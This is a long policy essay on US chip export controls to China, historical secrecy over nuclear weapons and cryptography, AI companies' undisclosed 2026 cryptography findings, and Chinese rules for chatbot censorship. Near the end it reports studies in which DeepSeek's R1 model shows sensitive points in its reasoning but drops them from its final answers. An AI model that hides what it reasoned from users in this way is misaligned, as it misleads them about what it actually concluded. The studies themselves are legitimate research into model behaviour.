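The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, issued the first broad rule on 7 October 2022. Exporters needed a licence for chips that exceeded both a limit on calculating speed and a limit on how quickly they exchange data with other chips. BIS measures calculating speed as total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip handles. The TPP limit was 4,800, and Nvidia's H100, the leading chip of that period, has a TPP of about 16,000.

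To comply with the rule, Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers versions of its chips that calculated as fast as before but communicated more slowly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) ended those sales by dropping the communication limit, so slower communication no longer exempted a chip. Nvidia then designed the H20 to meet the new limits. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* reports that the H100 is 3.3 to 6.7 times as fast as the H20, but the H20 still outperformed most of what Chinese factories could make in volume.

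The Trump administration began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025, lifted the ban in July, and in August agreed with Nvidia and AMD that the government would take a share of their Chinese sales. It also abandoned the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which the Bureau of Industry and Security had issued in the last days of the Biden administration but never enforced. That rule was much broader and would have controlled the weights of some closed models as well as chips.

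In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200, which has the same calculating speed as the H100 and more memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms a month later. Officials would consider each application on its merits, instead of presuming a refusal, if the chip's TPP was below 21,000, more than four times the 2022 limit. An exporter could send China no more than half as many units as it had shipped to American customers, and a US laboratory had to test samples from each shipment. The government would take 25% of the sales.

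BIS approved far more chips for sale to China than companies delivered. Between December 2025 and May 2026, it approved 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips that companies had asked to sell, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). None had arrived by May, and in July a Commerce official told Congress that shipments had started but were very few. Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion in Chinese sales of this generation of chips for the quarter ending on 25 October. In November it announced that it had stopped shipping them, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Earlier Chinese orders reported in BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) imply a price of about $27,000 a chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy some 90,000 chips, about a tenth of the number BIS had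 approved.

Beijing was responsible for much of the shortfall. It wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips and was reportedly worried about hidden vulnerabilities in American ones, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026). According to the Financial Express article, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. They would be worth around $16 billion, far more than Nvidia's reported sales, so unless Nvidia or its middlemen still owned most of them, one of the figures is wrong. In any case, the American controls did not keep these chips out, because Washington had agreed to sell them and China had turned them away.

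### Smuggled chips

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, contains the most thorough public estimate of chip smuggling. Its central estimate is that smugglers had brought the computing power of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's.

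Individual cases vary widely in size. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, equivalent to about 141,000 H100s, to a company that was passing them on to China. In the indictment, they explicitly trace only $510 million worth to China. Bloomberg journalists found that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, seemed to have tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported. Epoch AI's list also includes a broker who handled 4,800 chips and a college student who handled six.

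The public allegations, most of them unproven in court, add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The first started from these cases and assumed that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of the trade, though the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. This gave about 530,000. The second started from the number of dealers in China and the volumes they sell, and gave about 700,000. The central figure of 660,000 is a weighted blend of the two, and both depend heavily on guesses about undetected trade.

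Stricter rules also make smuggling more profitable. The *Financial Times* reported that more than $1 billion worth of chips were smuggled between April and July 2025, when the H20 ban was in force. But enforcement can work when a transit country cooperates. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, its government began requiring permits for moving American AI chips. 80,000 Hours reports that Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%.

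### Rented chips

A Chinese company can rent time in a foreign data centre to train a model without owning the chips or having them in China. American rules generally allowed this until late 2026. Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. In a 2025 case described by 80,000 Hours, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model.

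Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expects rented chips to provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. BIS had long been able to attach conditions to exports but had not done so.

It did so on 16 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 750 H100s. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if the data centre later starts to serve such customers. Exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now generally require a licence too.

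The rule is too recent for anyone to know how well it works. BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that share work, but a company might still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected ones. The rented capacity would be enough to run many trained models, though it would be awkward to use for one large training run.

### China's own production

China has responded to the controls by trying to make nearly every part of a chip at home. Its best AI chips come from Huawei, which doesn't have access to ASML's most advanced machines. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026. American companies would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million, so Huawei's output would be about 1% to 2% of theirs.

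Memory may hold Huawei back as much as lithography does. Only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 used Chinese-made memory, according to 80,000 Hours, and the rest used stockpiled or smuggled memory or slower substitutes. Chinese companies also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, which are made for games and design and fall just under the export limits. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply two-thirds of China's AI computing power at the end of 2027.

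### How far behind China is

80,000 Hours puts American computing power at roughly 16 times China's in late 2026, but gives no source. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives a lower ratio of about 10 for May 2025. A Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025, cited by the online journal Just Security, estimates that the United States has 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power and China 14%, a ratio of about five.

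Figures in Epoch AI's smuggling report cast doubt on the ratio of 16 for the end of 2025. If 660,000 H100-equivalents were 3% of the world's computing power and a third of China's, the world had about 22 million and China about 2 million. Sixteen times China's total would have been 32 million, more than existed worldwide. The ratio could still be right for late 2026 if American companies added chips much faster during the year, or if it leaves out computing power that Chinese companies rent. With the Federal Reserve's figure of 74% for the American share, the same totals give a ratio of about eight. China's total is uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including rented chips, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

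Estimates of how far China's best models lag behind America's agree more closely. 80,000 Hours puts the lag at six and a half months. The closest primary data come from Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index of capability. On that index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and always by between four and 14 months. Britain's AI Security Institute found a similar lag of four to seven months for the leading Chinese open-weight models.

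scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains that these figures measure how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese models are now, which may differ from the time China will take to reach today's frontier. The lag shrinks on the day of a Chinese release and grows again with the next American one. In July 2026, soon after the Chinese company Moonshot released a strong new version of its Kimi model, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that American companies were building systems that could restore some of the American lead.

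### How much delay a lead in chips buys

A simple calculation connects the two numbers. Effective compute is the amount of computing power that goes into AI, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a method becomes twice as efficient, the same chips provide twice the effective compute. Suppose that the leader has R times as much as the follower and that both countries' effective compute grows by a factor of g every year. The follower reaches the leader's present level after t years, when g^t = R, so

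t = ln(R) / ln(g).

With a ratio of 16 and 15-fold annual growth, the delay is 2.77/2.71, or about one year. The growth rate is an assumption. Kembery cites an estimate that the efficiency of language models doubles every 8.4 months, or grows 2.7-fold a year, so 15-fold growth would require physical computing power to grow about 5.6-fold a year. The table shows how the delay changes with other assumptions.

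| Yearly growth of effective compute | Delay at a ratio of 5 | Delay at a ratio of 10 | Delay at a ratio of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 12 months | 17 months | 21 months |
| 10 times | 8 months | 12 months | 14 months |
| 15 times | 7 months | 10 months | 12 months |
| 30 times | 6 months | 8 months | 10 months |

*Illustrative figures. They assume that capability depends only on effective compute and that both countries use it equally well.*

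The same lead in chips produces a shorter delay when progress is faster. Because the delay grows with the logarithm of the lead, each extra month requires a larger increase in the lead than the last. At growth of 15 times a year, a two-year delay would need a 225-fold lead.

80,000 Hours cites a similar estimate of 13 months based on computing power alone, which is twice the observed lag. The difference may be partly because the true ratio is lower. With a ratio of five and growth of 15 times, the formula gives seven months, which is close to the observed lag.

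If the ratio really is 16, copying probably accounts for much of the difference. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a better one, closes about half the gap and helps Chinese companies as much as having four times as many chips would. This is consistent with the formula, in which cutting the ratio from 16 to four halves the delay to six months. Followers also save computing power because they can read published research and need not repeat every failed experiment.

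The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, points out that the United States and China each divide their chips among many companies and uses. A country's total is therefore a poor guide to the largest training run that one company can afford. This division does not obviously favour China. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu together.

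The controls are also not the only cause of the lag, because American companies would have more chips than Chinese ones even without them. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that the controls make computing power about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, and that they spend about a quarter as much on chips as American companies. If their budgets stayed the same, removing the controls would give Chinese companies 1.6 times as many chips and, at growth of 15 times a year, shorten the delay by about two months. They might also spend more if they could buy freely. The 3.4 million chips in the export applications would more than double the stock that ChinaTalk estimates and shorten the delay by about three and a half months.

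These effects are small for so large a policy, but they include only the effects of restricting chip sales. Without the controls on lithography machines and memory, China might by now be making far more chips itself, though nobody has a good estimate of how many more.

By the same calculation, if smugglers supply a third of China's computing power, stopping them completely would add slightly less than two months to the delay. Cutting off rented chips, at a quarter of the total, would add a little over one month.

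### Time, bargaining power and substitutes

The best argument for the controls may be that they limit how many AI systems a country can run, rather than how far its models lag. RAND compares AI systems to employees, whose number depends on how many chips a country has to run them. A country with a tenth of the computing power can run about a tenth as many copies of an equally good model, so the disadvantage is proportional rather than logarithmic. A government that wanted thousands of AI agents to search foreign software for weaknesses would notice the difference. Anthropic, which has an interest in the matter because it competes with Chinese developers, argues that limited computing power keeps them from catching up.

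The lag also gives people time to adapt. For example, when an American model turns out to be good at breaking into computers, software companies have about half a year to fix their products before they should expect a Chinese model of the same quality.

The controls also give Washington something to bargain with. Malaysia changed its rules under the threat of losing chips, and BIS announced the rule on rented computing three days before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. But the United States can offer to relax them only if it is prepared to give up the delay the controls provide. The H200 decision was such a concession, and it is not clear that Washington got much for it.

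Critics argue that the controls push China to build the industry they are meant to hold back. The American Action Forum, a policy institute in Washington, compares them to the Cold War controls on exports to the Soviet bloc, which delayed the spread of technology without preventing it, and warns that American firms could permanently lose markets. The cost to Nvidia is hard to judge. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule on rented computing could reduce Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in a year, while Nvidia expected no overall effect because other customers were waiting for its chips.

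The evidence is mixed on whether the controls push China to develop its own chips. Beijing turned away H200s that its companies wanted, which suggests that it would keep pursuing independence even if free trade resumed. The controls have probably made that effort more urgent, but Huawei's output was still tiny in 2026. If Huawei's factories catch up in the 2030s, the United States will have gained years of advantage but lost its ability to restrict China's supply of advanced chips.

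Export controls do much less to stop criminals and terrorists, who need only a few chips to run an open-weight model. Better algorithms also keep reducing the number of chips a given capability requires. Kembery cites a projection that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of capability will fall about a thousandfold in five years. A limit that keeps a dangerous capability out of reach today will therefore stop doing so unless officials keep tightening it, and eventually it would have to cover ordinary computers.

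The controls also do not make American models safer. 80,000 Hours notes that chips not sold to China mostly go to buyers in the United States, where cloud companies cannot meet demand, so the controls may even speed up AI development in the country that is already ahead. A longer lead would let American developers slow down and test their systems more carefully without falling behind China, but the export rules do not require them to.

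## Official secrecy in nuclear weapons and cryptography

Besides restricting exports of physical goods, governments have tried to control knowledge by stopping scientists from publishing it or foreigners from receiving it. The United States did this with nuclear weapons from the 1940s and with cryptography, the mathematics of protecting messages and data, from the 1970s. A nuclear weapon requires rare material as well as knowledge, but anyone with a computer can use an encryption method once they know it. Comparing the two helps show how much secrecy achieves when there is no scarce material to control as well.

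### Nuclear weapons

#### The physicists' silence

Early in 1939 physicists learned that uranium atoms can split and release energy. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, realised that if each split also released enough neutrons to split more atoms, the chain reaction might make a bomb. He asked colleagues in the United States, Britain and France not to publish their measurements. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its neutron count in April. Within days, two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about a possible new explosive.

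In *Restricted Data* (2021), a history of American nuclear secrecy, Alex Wellerstein stresses that scientists began this secrecy before any government ordered it. Their second attempt, which the physicist Gregory Breit organised in 1940, was more successful than the first. American journals sent papers on uranium to a committee of scientists, which held back the sensitive ones until after the war. Fermi and Szilard had also withheld a measurement showing that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists tested less pure graphite, concluded that graphite would not work, and relied on heavy water, which was very scarce. Historians disagree about how much this delayed them.

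In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded from their silence that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

#### Born secret

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made wartime secrecy permanent. It created a category called restricted data, which covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that explodes), or using that material to generate power. Only the new Atomic Energy Commission could release it. Ordinarily an official has to classify a document to make it secret, but restricted data was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even a private citizen who had never seen a government file, so people came to call it "born secret".

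The act also stopped the United States from sharing this knowledge with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the first bombs. Britain developed its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

The Soviet Union already had much of what the act protected. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, who worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, had passed on details of its design. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, followed that design closely. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judges that Soviet scientists could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without the spies. If so, perfect secrecy would have delayed the Soviet bomb by about two years.

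#### Secrets and fissile material

Designing the bomb was a small part of the work. According to *Atomic Audit* (1998), a study of the cost of American nuclear weapons, more than 80% of the Manhattan Project's budget went to the two sites that produced fissile material, and about 4% went to Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed. Wellerstein criticises the popular idea that the bomb had one secret that a spy could steal. Much of the necessary knowledge was about running very large factories, and a country with that knowledge still needed the factories and the ore.

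In 1964 the American weapons laboratory at Livermore tested how much the secrecy of nuclear weapon designs still mattered. It hired young physicists with no experience of nuclear weapons and asked them to design one from public sources. In less than three years they produced a design that the laboratory's experts thought would probably work. Several dozen countries have since had physicists as good as these, but only nine have nuclear weapons. The difficulty of getting fissile material explains much of this gap, along with alliances and inspection, but design secrets can't explain it.

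Secrecy did help keep the material scarce. In 1960 the United States persuaded West Germany and the Netherlands to classify their research on centrifuges, which enrich uranium in smaller and less conspicuous plants than older methods. The secrecy held for about 15 years. Then Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who had worked for a Dutch contractor, went home with centrifuge designs, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Even with the designs, Pakistan needed years to build a working plant. Secrecy about factories therefore seems to have delayed the spread of weapons for longer than secrecy about bombs, because anyone who stole the designs still had to do the industrial work.

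#### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article on how hydrogen bombs work. Its author, Howard Morland, had no access to secret documents and had relied on published material, visits and interviews. The government said the article contained restricted data and went to court to stop it. In March, Judge Robert Warren forbade publication because he thought that wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war, which would be worse than wrongly curtailing the magazine's rights.

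The ban lasted about six months. During the case, a researcher found reports with similar information on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Officials had declassified them by mistake. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter in which Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, gave much of the same information. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue.

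By suing, the government publicly confirmed that Morland was roughly right and gave him a much larger audience. Still, nobody has shown that the article helped any country build a hydrogen bomb. A country would first have needed an ordinary nuclear bomb and the fissile material for it. The appeal court never ruled on whether the government may declare a private citizen's ideas secret, so the born-secret rule remains law.

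### Cryptography

#### Reviewing academic papers

Encryption turns a message into a form that only someone with the right key can read. Until the 1970s most American encryption experts worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects official communications and intercepts foreign ones. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a way for two people who had never met to agree on a key over a line that anyone could tap. A year later three researchers at MIT developed RSA, a practical system based on a similar idea.

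The NSA feared losing its near-monopoly on cryptography. In 1977 one of its employees, writing as a private individual, warned an engineers' association that publishing cryptography papers might violate arms export laws. In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on two encryption inventions, one of them by a professor in Wisconsin, and lifted them after protests. The agency's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then asked to review papers before publication. In 1981 a committee that included academics recommended a voluntary system. Some researchers submitted papers, but the agency could only request changes.

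Controlling American universities could not have contained the ideas in any case. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, had discovered the same methods between 1970 and 1974, and their work stayed secret until 1997. The Stanford and MIT researchers found the methods a few years after GCHQ, without knowing of its work. IBM kept a different discovery from outside researchers for longer. In 1974 its researchers found a powerful general technique for testing the strength of ciphers, and they kept it secret after consulting the NSA. Academics published the technique in 1990.

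#### Export limits

Export law had more effect, because it applied to companies that wanted to stay in business. The United States treated strong encryption as a munition, and in the 1990s companies could easily export ordinary software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the work of trying every possible key. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^26 times as many. Netscape therefore offered a strong version of its web browser in the United States and a weak one abroad. In 1995 a French researcher using idle computers took eight days to decrypt a message encrypted by the weak version.

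The rules did little to stop individuals. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released the free encryption program Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991, and within days people had copied it abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and brought no charges. Because the rules did not cover printed books, his supporters also published the program's code in books, shipped them to Europe, and scanned the pages back into a computer.

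Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 after officials told him that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge decided that computer code is speech under the First Amendment, and an appeal panel agreed in May 1999 that the licensing system was unconstitutional. The court then withdrew that decision so that more judges could rehear the case. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the government avoided a final ruling, as it had in the *Progressive* case, by letting companies export most encryption products after a single review and letting programmers post open-source code after notifying officials.

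By the late 1990s, US export limits on encryption were holding back American companies more than foreign buyers. A 1999 survey at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The limits probably did keep weak encryption in common use for most of the decade, which would have made interception easier for the NSA, but the agency has never published what it gained.

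The export rule was still making the government's own citizens less safe 15 years after it was relaxed. Programmers had left the weak export modes in their software, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could exploit them against many modern browsers and websites.

### When publication helps defenders

People who study security have argued for a long time about whether to publish weaknesses. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), ask when publication gives more help to attackers than to the people trying to stop them. Their answer depends on five things:

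- whether attackers or defenders would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it elsewhere
- how well each side can understand and use what it reads
- how many more people would work on a defence if they knew about the problem
- whether an effective defence exists
- how hard it is to get that defence to everyone who needs it.

Software flaws score well on most of these criteria. Attackers may already know about a flaw, the manufacturer can usually fix it, and an automatic update can deliver the fix to millions of machines in days. Researchers therefore usually tell the manufacturer first and publish after a fixed period, often 90 days. A manufacturer that expected the flaw to stay secret would have less reason to fix it quickly.

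Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers should not simply adopt this practice. Some AI research exposes weaknesses in people and institutions that a software update cannot fix. If a paper explains how to imitate a person's voice, banks can eventually stop accepting voices as proof of identity, but grandparents will still trust a caller who sounds like a grandchild in distress. Criminals may also need little skill to use the method if the paper comes with working code. But the argument does not justify secrecy for all AI research. A method for detecting faults in a model helps defenders far more than attackers. Under the first of the five questions, publishing even a dangerous result can be the better choice if attackers are about to find it anyway.

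Trying to control research on software flaws can weaken defence. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that coordinate their export controls, agreed to control systems for creating, delivering and operating "intrusion software", to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. When the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed American rules in 2015, security researchers objected that they might need a licence to report a flaw to a foreign manufacturer or share a testing tool with a colleague abroad. Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Japan because of the legal uncertainty. In 2017 the members exempted reporting flaws and responding to attacks, but the United States did not issue its own rule until 2021. Meanwhile, the spyware industry kept growing, partly in countries outside the group.

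### The undisclosed discoveries of 2026

A weakness in the mathematics behind encryption is harder to deal with than an ordinary software flaw. Switching to a different method may protect against it, but organisations can take years to replace the old one in every server, payment terminal and satellite.

On 2 December 2026 the NSA told the owners of American national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. These experimental machines could one day solve certain problems much faster than ordinary computers. *Feds: AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes the NSA's new reason for haste, which was that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. In a joint statement that day, the NSA and two other federal cybersecurity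 offices said that these discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto) reports that eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the call for a faster move.

Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the post-quantum standards of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US civilian encryption standards.

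The companies also said that the weaknesses were unrelated to theoretical papers Anthropic published on 30 November. Those papers concern the mathematics behind two of the new standards, and outside cryptographers found no practical danger in them. Early news reports confused the weaknesses with the papers. For example, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the NSA's advice to the papers.

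#### Who knows what

The US government, OpenAI and Anthropic have not named the affected methods. The two companies are also withholding how and exactly when they found the weaknesses, but say they promptly informed the government and consulted it on what to disclose. The head of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, said publicly that it had received a briefing, so at least one other company had some warning. Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that, as he understands it, the people who know the details have promised not to reveal them. Most academic cryptographers and nearly everyone who has to replace the encryption do not have those details.

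Nobody outside this circle can say how long the secret has lasted, because the companies date the discovery only to "recent months". They have not set a date for publication, although a manufacturer with a software flaw would normally have a deadline.

#### What defenders have to do

Defenders can start without knowing the weaknesses, because the main remedy is the same whichever method is affected. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, the NSA says operators should list where they use cryptography, track the vulnerable systems, require the new methods in whatever they buy, and plan to replace hardware they cannot update. The most urgent parts are those that check whether a device's built-in software is genuine, since these often cannot be changed after purchase. Systems should also be able to switch methods quickly if another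 weakness appears. For equipment that has to wait, the NSA suggests larger versions of some established methods as a stopgap.

The timetables differ widely. From 1 January 2027, newly bought national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their systems by mid-2027, and Google aims for 2029. Otto gives 2030 as the new deadline for the whole US government, but Matishak and Martin describe a schedule in which the most important systems change in 2030 and 2031 and the rest by 2035. Britain asks large organisations to have a plan by 2028 and to finish by 2035, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

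The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. A hospital that changes its encryption in 2028 will protect new records, but not copies that somebody intercepted in 2025.

#### Costs of the secrecy

A hospital or water company with few engineers needs to know which systems to change first. NIST's only statement, on 3 December, did not name the affected methods or give technical details. Soghoian fears that frightened organisations will rush the change without enough testing and cause failures. The official advice partly addresses this by identifying the equipment that is hardest to update, but a bank cannot learn from it whether the discoveries affect one of its systems more than another.

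Silence also leaves room for rumours. On 29 November a man who said he had been briefed on Anthropic's paper posted its title online in scrambled form, and by the next morning somebody had unscrambled it. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, blames the alarm on people who would not wait for the proper disclosure. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, quotes a critic who blames Anthropic for keeping a harmless result secret for weeks, but replies that there were other, more serious findings. After the NSA's warning, experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they still advised businesses to adopt the new methods quickly.

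The NSA's two jobs make it harder to trust, because an agency that intercepts foreign messages may gain from a weakness that endangers its own citizens. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about these weaknesses, and acknowledges that only people with access to classified information could answer. There is no public evidence that it did, but the question is reasonable given the technique that IBM kept quiet from 1974. The US government has a process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws it finds, but Soghoian thinks the process favours secrecy and probably does not cover mathematical discoveries.

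On Shevlane and Dafoe's five questions, there is still a good case for a short period of secrecy. A defence exists, most defenders can adopt it without the details, and distributing it is slow. Full publication now would give attackers a method of attack years before many organisations could protect themselves. It is harder to decide whether to name only the affected methods, which would help defenders set priorities but also show rival researchers where to look.

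### Independent rediscovery

Secrecy is harder to justify if somebody else is about to make the same discovery. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports caution about disclosure but warns that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on cryptography, has a commercial interest in the field as co-founder of an encryption company, but the history supports her warning. Outsiders discovered RSA about four years after GCHQ had secretly developed its own version, and IBM's technique stayed out of the open literature for 16 years.

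A simple calculation shows what this means for the present case. Suppose that other researchers are equally likely to make the discovery at any time, and that on average they would need τ years. The chance that nobody has found it after T years is then

P = e^(−T/τ).

The table compares two periods, both counted from December 2026. The first is the seven months or so that OpenAI and Anthropic have given themselves. The second is the four years until the end of 2030, when the most important US government systems should have new ways of exchanging keys.

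| Average time to rediscovery (τ) | Chance that the secret lasts 7 months | Chance that it lasts 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 16 years | 96% | 78% |
| 4 years | 86% | 37% |
| 1 year | 56% | 2% |

*Illustrative figures. They assume a constant chance of discovery and no leaks.*

The first two rows use the intervals from the IBM and GCHQ cases, which are only two examples from a time when few people worked on cryptography. AI that does mathematical research shortens the interval because it multiplies the number of serious attempts. With ten times as many attempts each year, each as likely to succeed as before, an average interval of 16 years would fall to about 19 months. The announcement may shorten it further, because foreign researchers now know, as Flyorov did in 1942, that Americans have found something worth looking for.

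Two American companies each found weaknesses within the same few months, but have not said whether they found the same ones. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the US government expects such AI capabilities to spread widely, including to criminals and foreign adversaries. The average lag of seven months between Chinese and American models is only a rough guide to how soon that could happen, because it measures general capability rather than skill in cryptography, and the relevant models were unreleased. If the real lag is close to seven months, a Chinese developer could find the same weaknesses at about the time OpenAI and Anthropic finish protecting their own systems, and years before most hospitals and small businesses protect theirs.

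OpenAI and Anthropic have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These steps can slow a thief or a malicious customer, but not a foreign laboratory with its own model.

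## Rules on what AI systems may say and show

Governments can restrict what AI systems tell or show everyone, in addition to keeping discoveries secret from people who might misuse them. China does this most broadly, requiring companies to demonstrate that a chatbot avoids forbidden content before the public may use it. The United States and the European Union have passed much narrower bans, particularly on sexual images of real people who did not consent to them.

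### How China approves a chatbot

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and six other departments issued the Interim Measures for generative AI. According to Conventus Law (2023), the measures took effect on 15 August. They cover services for the public in mainland China and exempt models that a company or university uses only internally. According to Asia Growth Partners, a consultancy, providers' main duties are to keep output in line with "socialist core values", prevent illegal and false content, label AI-generated material and deal with complaints.

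A provider whose service could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register with the regulator before release. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese technical standards, explains that a document of March 2024 set out what this assessment should check. A more detailed national standard took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), a translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, shows the steps:

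1. The company checks a sample from each source of training data. If more than 5% of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy", it may not use that source. It then filters whatever it keeps.
2. It writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks and updates them every month. When it tries at least 1,000 of them on the model, 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.
3. It writes at least 500 questions that the model must refuse and another 500 that it must answer. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions and no more than 5% of the permitted ones.
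4. After release, it monitors what users type and suspends those who keep entering forbidden content.

The standard requires models to answer some questions on China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a chatbot that refused to discuss Chinese politics at all would fail. The company has to teach it acceptable answers, which users will find harder to recognise as censorship than a refusal. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

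Since September 2025, separate rules have required visible labels on AI-made text, images, audio and video, and hidden marks in the files. Rules on human-like services, such as companion chatbots, followed on 15 July 2026. Their December 2025 draft required providers to warn users who showed signs of dependence and to have a person take over when a user talked about suicide.

### Refusals in Chinese models

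For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers asked DeepSeek's R1 model to comment on 646 politically sensitive topics, once as issues in China and once without mentioning China. Some requests produced only the error message "Content Exists Risk". In other cases, sensitive points appeared in the model's visible reasoning but not in its final answer.

Chinese models differ greatly in how much they refuse to answer. *R1dacted* (2025) describes a collection of 10,030 prompts built around R1's refusals. Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of them, mostly about the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989. The comparison favours QwQ, because the prompts were selected for R1's weak points, and a count of refusals misses slanted answers. Alibaba may also rely more on filters outside the model.

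In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), researchers examined 300 answers from a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 and found that in 96% of the refusals, the model's reasoning had stopped almost as soon as it began. But when they forced the reasoning to stop early on 100 varied questions, the model refused only three, so the early stop is mostly a symptom of refusal, not its cause.

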